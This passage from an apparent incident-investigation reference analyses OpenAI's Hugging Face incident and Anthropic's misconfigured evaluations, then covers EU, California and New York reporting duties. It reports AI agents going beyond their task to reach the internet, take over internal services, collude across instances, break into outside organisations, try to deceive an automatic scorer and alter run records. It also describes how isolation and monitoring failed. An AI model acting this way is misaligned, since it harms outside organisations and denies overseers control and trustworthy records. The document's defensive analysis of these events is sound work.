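Two reports published on 26 August examined the incident. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI described the events and the changes it planned. The other report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came from two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They found that about 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend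 to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but lacked its usual filters in these tests.

| Date (2026) | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team observed some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | Staff traced it to the test, and those on call advised that the test need not stop |
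| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI closed the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |
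| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly |

Four causes contributed to the incident, and each needs its own test. The roles and tests below come from an analysis of the two reports, not from OpenAI's own classification.

| Cause | Level | Role | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents went beyond their task | Model | Trigger | Give another model the same tasks in a sealed copy of the environment |
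| Filters were off | Settings and infrastructure | Amplifier | Run the same model with the filters on |
| Isolation was weaker than assumed | Settings and infrastructure | Amplifier | Try to cross the boundary with a harmless test program |
| Staff recognised the danger late | People and organisation | Concealer | Give the June alert to staff as an exercise |

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting around restrictions, often when a task was broken and had no proper solution. One cause of the model's behaviour was therefore how people had prepared the training.

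The tests had a similar problem. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another. If both figures count separate tasks, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The association is strong, but hard tasks also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that working longer itself made agents more likely to join the exchange. Running solvable versions of the same tasks for the same length of time would help separate the two effects.

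The two reports also describe the motive differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, because they believed it would check how they had reached an answer. OpenAI had not implemented that check. The motive affects the remedy, because blocking access to answers would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scoring.

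**Disabled filters.** After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. This is good evidence against blaming the model alone, but weaker evidence about which safeguard matters, because OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together. The results are preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs.

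Leaving the filters on would have defeated the purpose of a test that measures full ability. Such tests therefore depend more heavily on isolation.

The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach shared internal services that were connected to the internet. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access was not enough. In early July it closed the specific routes it had found, but agents were on the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt service started. The repair fixed the trigger but left in place a shared service through which separate agents could still communicate.

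**Late detection.** OpenAI staff had warning signs from late May, and the June alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Much of the delay therefore came from how people interpreted the signals. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not realise in early July how significant the messages between agents were.

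OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, about monitoring that it expanded after the incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test.

The independent investigation has limits that any operator should expect in a case like this. OpenAI had locked the research model away to contain the danger, so Wijk and colleagues could not run it or replay the incident with it. Agents had altered about 7% of the roughly 1,300 run records, though only in small tests as far as the investigators could tell. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although some of the agents in the attack ran the same model. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards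 and planned repairs were. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of root causes should examine whether the planned measures would reliably address them, and that it could take weeks or months.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in its own tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

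At both companies, a test reached real systems because its boundary was weaker than people assumed. Anthropic's description suggests that the fault was in the settings. That would explain why the models could reach real systems, but not whether they would have stopped if they had recognised a real target. An operator could test this by repeating the mistake in a sealed copy of the environment with imitation targets, some of them clearly marked as belonging to an outside organisation. If the models attack those too, correcting the settings removes the immediate danger but doesn't change the models' behaviour.

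### Who must report, and when

Most of the EU AI Act's monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as selecting job applicants, and safety components of certain regulated products. The provider develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer uses it, though one organisation can be both.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority, and suspend use. It must also tell the provider immediately about a serious incident, and then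 tell the authority. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most powerful models.

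| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system, to the market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | A serious incident, once a causal link to the system is established or reasonably likely | Immediately, and at most 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure |
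| California SB 53 | A frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | A large frontier developer, to the state | A safety incident as the law defines it | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |

California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. In the EU, the Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, so its practical effect depends on the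 same dates. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay.

Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. It also requires the provider to inform the authorities before making any change to the system during its investigation that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Saving the snapshot and trace before any repair, as the previous section recommends, helps meet that requirement.

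Most failures described in this reference would fall outside these rules. The calendar agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, and a faulty prompt or setting that harms nobody is not a serious incident even in a high-risk system. An index that returned irrelevant passages for eleven days would usually go unreported. So would a misfiled gas report if the tenant happened to be safe, although other operators need to hear about that near miss.

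California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower still. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to provoke it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents tried to deceive an automatic scorer, but whether that meets the definition is debatable.

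Other laws may still apply. The calendar agent's email disclosed health information, so the employer may have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. An operator should therefore sort each incident by the kind of harm as well as the kind of AI system.

### From knowing to telling

Legal deadlines usually start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, so they don't limit how long it can go unnoticed. In a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access happened in June 2026. OpenAI knew of it in August, and the report came on 10 September.

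At least 32 days therefore passed before OpenAI knew, and at least 10 more passed before the report, for a total of between 72 and 101 days. Under a 15-day limit like California's, a report on 10 September would have been on time only if OpenAI had first known on 26 August or later. Such a limit would not have shortened the time between June and August, before OpenAI knew.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found the connection nine days after the first break-in. It informed the company that day and the public a day later. An operator should record when the affected people and the authority each learned of an incident, along with the dates it keeps for measuring detection delay.

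The operator can notify people sooner if it decides in advance who may contact outsiders and what they may say while the cause is still unclear. An affected organisation can act before the investigation ends if it knows which accounts or data to protect.

### Making each finding change something

An investigation should change the hazard register, a signal, a test or a permission. A finding such as "staff should take more care" changes none of these. The table continues the medical appointment example.

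| Finding | Change | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The new prompt line made disclosures more common | **Test:** run the 200 replays before every prompt release | Put the line back in a test copy; the test must fail |
| The model received private titles it did not need | **Permission:** software removes them before the model writes an email | Search the contexts of new email steps for private test titles; there should be none |
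| The wording check missed a paraphrase | **Signal:** compare data labels as well as words | Send a paraphrase of a private test event to a test mailbox; the system must hold it |
| The user agreed to the new time without seeing the email | **Register:** add uninformed consent as a hazard, with an owner | Ask a sample of users what they agreed to |

Each new check should fail on the snapshot from the day of the incident and pass on the repaired version. If it passes on both, it isn't detecting the fault. If the old model is no longer available, the operator can recreate the fault in the current system.

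OpenAI announced several changes of these kinds after the Hugging Face incident. It is changing permissions by restricting outbound connections from its research systems. It has also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. That rule addresses the decision on 27 June more directly than another alarm would. According to the report, some tools are still in development, including one for stopping tests across the company. A drill that repeats the June alert would show whether the new rule works.

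After a repair, the operator should also measure the original failure again and repeat its other tests. While investigating the 60-day backup failure, Wu's operators corrected a real fault in file ownership, but the backups kept failing because that fault was not the cause. In another case, a repair meant to improve error handling silently stopped twenty other scripts partway through.

Wu distinguishes three stages in learning from a failure: a repair in one place, a written rule that covers similar cases, and a program that searches the whole system for violations of the rule. Every recurrence recorded by June 2026 involved a lesson that had stopped at the first stage. Although this record comes from a single system, it supports closing an incident only after someone has searched for the same weakness elsewhere and seen the new check catch it.
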